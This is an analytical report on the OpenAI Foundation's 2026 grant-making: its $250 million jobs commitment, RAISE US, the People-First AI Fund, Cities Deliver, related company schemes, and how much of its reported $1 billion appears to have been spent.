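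Raimondo calls RAISE US "an independent effort" and has taken some steps to protect its independence. Corporate contributions will not pay for its Policy Lab, which studies AI's effects and recommends policies. The board of directors and advisory board announced in June include no executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft. The advisory board includes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, and Ai-jen Poo of the National Domestic Workers Alliance.

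It is unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation's money counts as corporate under the Policy Lab's rule. The Foundation is a charity, but it has close ties to OpenAI, and RAISE US listed it among "leading technology companies" in its launch statement. RAISE US has not said publicly whether the Foundation's money can support the lab. The safest choice would be to treat it as corporate money.

Even with that rule, the lab belongs to an organization that relies on companies for much of its budget and for places to run its pilots. RAISE US has also left national taxes out of its work, and that is the subject on which its recommendations could cost its largest donors the most. The omission is reasonable in one respect, because RAISE US needs governors of both parties and could lose the support of some in a fight over taxes. Still, it is unlikely to answer whether AI companies should pay more.

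Harry Holzer, a public policy professor, rejects the idea that industry money keeps experts from considering taxes. He belongs to a separate commission on AI and work that Raimondo co-chairs and Google funds, and he told the New York Times that the commission's members might consider an excess-profits tax. The commission's recommendations will be a better test of his claim than anything RAISE US has published so far.

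Jane Oates, who ran federal employment and training programs under President Obama, objects that states such as Texas and Massachusetts already raise private money and work with employers, and she doubts that Raimondo has looked closely at what they do. RAISE US says it will support existing efforts, such as Arkansas LAUNCH, rather than duplicate them. Sam Manning of GovAI, whose research on workers' capacity to adapt appeared earlier in the year, considers state pilots a good way to learn what works for different people.

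Raimondo agrees that past retraining was "ineffective" and presents the pilots as an attempt to find something better. She does not expect bold action from Congress in the next few years and does not think workers can wait for it, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* (2026). She told Chalfant that companies need time to reorganize around AI, so "we have a bit of time" before any large disruption. Her backers accept that spreading successful programs to every state will eventually require federal action.

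Jack Malde, a workforce policy researcher, doubts that better paths to new jobs will be enough. He told the New York Times that occupations which look safe today may not stay safe, so people may also need long-term income support. RAISE US has not announced a pilot for people who cannot find another job.

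## What the Foundation had launched by December 2026

Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the Economic Futures program's first initiatives "later this year". As of December 5, the Foundation did not appear to have launched anything under that name. It had backed RAISE US in June, but it is unknown whether that money came from the $250 million. The Foundation's other 2026 announcements with similar aims mostly concern AI tools for nonprofits, cities and people in poorer countries. None offers income support to displaced workers or tests a way of sharing AI's gains.

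### What happened to the jobs area

During 2026, the Foundation stopped mentioning jobs in descriptions of its work. In March, Taylor named "jobs and economic impact" as one of four areas that would share at least $1 billion. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* still included that area in June. On August 20, a Foundation recruitment post repeated the $1 billion goal but named only AI resilience, life sciences, and a newer program called AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy. The Foundation's home page listed the same three on October 1.

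The August post introduced its list with "including", so it did not formally drop jobs. But none of its examples of work already under way, such as research on Alzheimer's disease and the detection of biological threats, concerned workers. On November 5, the ten newest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page covered health data, farming, voice technology, cities, community grants, new directors and recruitment.

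The program still existed, however. In an advertisement for a head of its Econ Lab, online on August 19, a day before the recruitment post, the OpenAI Foundation cited the $250 million commitment. It listed the position under AI Resilience, so the home page may leave out jobs because that work is now part of a larger program. That would be an awkward fit, since the home page describes AI Resilience as support for "practical technical solutions", a phrase that doesn't suit wage-loss insurance or a public wealth fund.

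By November 25, the OpenAI Foundation's careers page no longer listed the Econ Lab job, and none of its 14 openings were in economics. The Foundation may have hired someone, stopped taking applications while it chose, or put the job on hold. Two other jobs from the August recruitment post, head of talent and chief of staff for AI Resilience, were also missing, so the Econ Lab job's removal is weak evidence that the Foundation had given up on the lab. The Foundation does not appear to have announced an appointment. A new head who started in December would still have to hire a team and choose projects, so the lab is unlikely to produce much research until well into 2027.

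A shortage of staff may explain part of the delay. In November the Foundation was still looking for a grant operations director, a senior grants officer and two accountants, who would help check applicants and pay out grants. But it still awarded $50 million to community nonprofits and opened a call for city projects that autumn. Those grants came from the civil society program, which Anna Makanju has led since April. The economic program had no publicly named head of its own, which may have delayed it more than the staff shortage did.

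The Foundation may still have made grants for jobs without announcing them. Funders often approve a grant months before they announce it, and some never announce small ones. An economist, for example, might already have money to study wage-loss insurance and be waiting to publish a research plan. But an unannounced grant cannot attract applicants, and other funders cannot avoid duplicating it. The May post promised open calls, and an open call on jobs would have to be public so that people could apply.

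### Related grants and schemes

The table lists announcements from June to November 2026 that overlap with the May post.

| Program | Date | Sum | Who pays | Closest idea in the May post | Link to the $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, remaining grants from the 2025 fund | June | $9.5 million | Foundation | AI tools for people whom existing services reach poorly | None known |
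| RAISE US | June 25 | Undisclosed share of more than $500 million | Foundation and 29 other backers | Help with changing jobs, wage-loss insurance | Unknown |
| AI forecasting for smallholder farmers | September 10 | Not on the home page | Not on the home page | AI for low- and middle-income countries | None known |
| Broadening the benefits of AI, starting with voice | September 21 | Not on the home page | Not on the home page | AI tools for people whom existing services reach poorly | None known |
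| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | October 1 | $50 million | Foundation | AI tools for people whom existing services reach poorly | None known |
| Cities Deliver | October 14 | $50 million | Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation | Governments' ability to deliver services | None known |
| King's Trust partnership | November 16 | £1 million | The company | Routes into work | None, because it is company money |

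The May post is broad enough to cover nearly everything in the table, so the Foundation could later count the 2026 People-First AI Fund and its share of Cities Deliver toward the $250 million. If it counted the full $100 million for both, 40% of the commitment would be used up before any of it had paid for a trial of wage-loss insurance or a dividend. There is no sign that the Foundation plans to do this.

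### The 2026 People-First AI Fund

On October 1, the Foundation named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million. The average grant is about $307,000, compared with just under $195,000 in the main 2025 round, because the Foundation gave more money to fewer organizations. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the 163 nonprofits are based in 35 states and Washington, D.C., and most are new to the fund.

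The grants are unrestricted, so a nonprofit can spend the money on salaries or rent as well as software. Recipients can also use any company's AI tools, or none. These terms partly address the concern that the Foundation's grants will mainly create customers for OpenAI. But the fund still exists to explore uses of AI, so a charity that simply wanted to hire more job counselors would be a poor fit.

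The fund's three priorities are community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Employment is not one of them, but the support services could help some people who have lost their jobs. Someone who falls behind on rent after a layoff, for example, may need help dealing with eviction sooner than help finding a new career. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, in California, gives free legal help to people facing poverty or unstable housing, and is testing AI tools for taking on new clients and serving them in several languages. JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools that help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction.

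These projects match an interest stated in the May post: AI that can help people with legal and financial questions. Several applicants also want to use AI to explain complicated benefit rules and simplify applications, which is close to the post's promise of easier access to unemployment insurance.

The most relevant example is the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, which helps rural schools claim public money already available for students' mental health services. According to the Foundation, the institute used AI in its back-office work and helped its partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The Foundation also says the number of students receiving services tripled. This is the funder's account of the grantee's past work, and it has no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

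The same approach could work for unemployment insurance, which many eligible people never collect. At the average payment of $451 a week, someone who receives benefits for 15 weeks gets about $6,800. If a nonprofit with a $307,000 grant helped about 46 more eligible people collect benefits for that long, the state's payments to them would exceed the grant. None of the three support-service groups the Foundation highlights works mainly on unemployment claims, but a future round of grants could easily prioritize that work.

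The arts and journalism grants have much less to do with displacement. They support organizations rather than people who have already lost their jobs, though journalists and artists may also lose work to AI. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and may build an AI guide for new listeners. Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make the state legislature's records easier to search, which has some connection to giving citizens a voice, a theme of the May post.

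In June, the OpenAI Foundation described the 2026 fund as part of its $1 billion plan. Because that plan covers every area, it is unclear from the description whether the fund also counts toward the $250 million. It probably does not, because in March Taylor listed community programs separately from jobs.

### Cities Deliver

Two weeks later, the Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation opened a $50 million worldwide call for projects that use AI to improve city services. Applicants must be nonprofits or other civil society institutions working with a city government. The Rockefeller Foundation says grants range from $500,000 to $2 million, so there would be between 25 and 100 recipients if all the money went to grants. Applications closed on November 29, so winners were unlikely to have been announced by December 5.

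The initiative covers public health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement. Only economic mobility, meaning people's chances of moving to a higher income, is directly about earnings. An equal split among the four would give it $12.5 million, but the funders have not promised one.

Earlier projects suggest what the funders like. The call grew out of a 2023 meeting that Rockefeller and OpenAI held with more than 40 civic leaders. Rockefeller then supported an AI flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro, a tool for forecasting dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia, and a platform for communicating with residents in Cape Town. It plans further grants to expand all three. These are useful public services in middle-income countries, which the May post singled out as a concern, but none is mainly about employment.

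The target of reaching up to 100 million people also favors this kind of project, because it works out to 50 cents per person. A flood warning can cost that little, since sending it to one more phone costs almost nothing. Help with finding a job is harder to provide at that price, because even a short talk with a counselor costs far more.

City projects are also limited in the United States because the states run unemployment insurance. A nonprofit working with Baltimore could build a tool that helps residents fill in a claim, but the city could not replace Maryland's claims software or hire more people to answer the state's phones. The Foundation promised in its May post to improve governments' ability to deliver, and it would do more for displaced American workers if it also funded work with state agencies.

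It is not clear how much of the $50 million comes from each foundation. Makanju spoke for the OpenAI Foundation in the announcement, which suggests that its share comes from the civil society program she runs rather than from Economic Futures. Inside Philanthropy describes her program as focused more on getting AI tools and training to nonprofits than on making grants. That description fits Cities Deliver only partly, since its grants are fairly large, but it helps explain why so many of the year's announcements concern the use of AI.

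### Farmers and voice technology

Two September announcements may come closest to the hopes for poorer countries expressed in the May post. The OpenAI Foundation's home page lists "AI forecasting for smallholder farmers", dated September 10, and "Broadening the benefits of AI, starting with voice", dated September 21. The page gives no amounts or recipients for either.

Smallholders are farmers with little land, who often eat part of what they grow and sell the rest. They have no employer to lay them off, so unemployment insurance and wage-loss insurance would not help them. A good forecast might help them decide when to plant or whether to buy fertilizer. In May, Siddarth and Zaremba promised to pay for economic evaluations of how AI can help people in different places. A forecasting project would suit such an evaluation well, because researchers could offer forecasts in some villages before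 others and compare harvests and incomes. The evaluation would belong mainly to the program's measurement strand.

The voice project's title suggests spoken access to AI, which matters for people who cannot read well or whose language has little written material online. Spoken access could also help displaced workers. For example, a warehouse worker who reads little English might give up on a long form but manage a conversation about benefits. The title does not make clear whether the project will do anything like this.

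Both projects may be worthwhile, but they differ from most of what the May post described. They are meant to raise incomes by giving people better tools, while wage-loss insurance and public wealth funds would protect people when AI lowers their incomes. A charity can pursue both approaches, but by December the Foundation had announced more projects of the first kind.

### The company's own schemes

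OpenAI the company has separate programs, which should not count toward the Foundation's promise. These include OpenWorks, for small businesses. On November 16, the company also announced a partnership with the King's Trust, a British youth charity. OpenAI is donating £1 million to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills for work over 18 months, with priority for those not in work, education or training.

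If the scheme reaches 25,000 people, the donation comes to £40 each. By comparison, a place on the Per Scholas computer course had a net cost of $4,459. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Backs UK Youth AI Training With £1 Million Donation* (2026) reports that participants will get practical lessons and nationally recognized qualifications. The King's Trust may add its own money, but £40 will not buy much teaching, so the scheme will most likely give many people a short introduction to AI.

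The scheme could reach young people who have never had a job, a group that most help for displaced workers misses. A qualification could help them get a first interview if employers recognize it. The best test would be to track participants' employment and compare it with that of similar young people who had to wait for a place.

The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that "operates independently". Counting the company's programs toward the $250 million would give the Foundation credit for money it had not spent.

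### How much the Foundation spent in 2026

The Foundation did not give a spending total for the year in its statements. In the August recruitment post, it said it was "well on [its] way" to the $1 billion that Taylor had planned by about March 2027, but gave no figure.

The only totals come from news reports in early December. 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, and 凤凰网 both give $1 billion in commitments over eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid. Both reports also discuss the Foundation's new tax filing, but it only covers the period up to December 31, 2025, so the 2026 figures must come from somewhere else. 东方财富网 gives them directly after a comment from a Foundation spokesperson, who may well have supplied them.

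The Foundation would meet the $1 billion goal only by counting commitments rather than payments. A three-year, $3 million grant counts in full as a commitment on the day the board approves it, but the recipient might get only $1 million in the first year.

Payments have still grown fast. Even $200 million during 2026 would be nearly five times the 2025 total of about $41 million. Inside Philanthropy reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing. A listing could make cash easier to raise.

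The public announcements account for only part of the $1 billion:

- $59.5 million from the two People-First announcements in 2026;
- $100 million planned for life sciences;
- more than $130 million in AI resilience grants that Zaremba was finalizing in June;
- up to $50 million for Cities Deliver.

These come to about $340 million, which leaves about $660 million. The remainder could include the gift to RAISE US, the farming and voice projects, a health data project from September, larger grants for medicine or resilience, and perhaps unannounced grants for jobs.

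The reported $1 billion could also include the $250 million, if the board approved the whole program as one commitment in May. A quarter of the total might then have few or no recipients yet. A board can legitimately count money it has set aside before choosing grantees, but the total would be a poor measure of how much help had reached people.

The Foundation's 2026 tax return should settle some of this, because charities must name each US organization they gave more than $5,000 and state the purpose of the grant. That return may not appear until late 2027. The Foundation could answer the question much sooner by publishing its approved grants and the program that paid for each.
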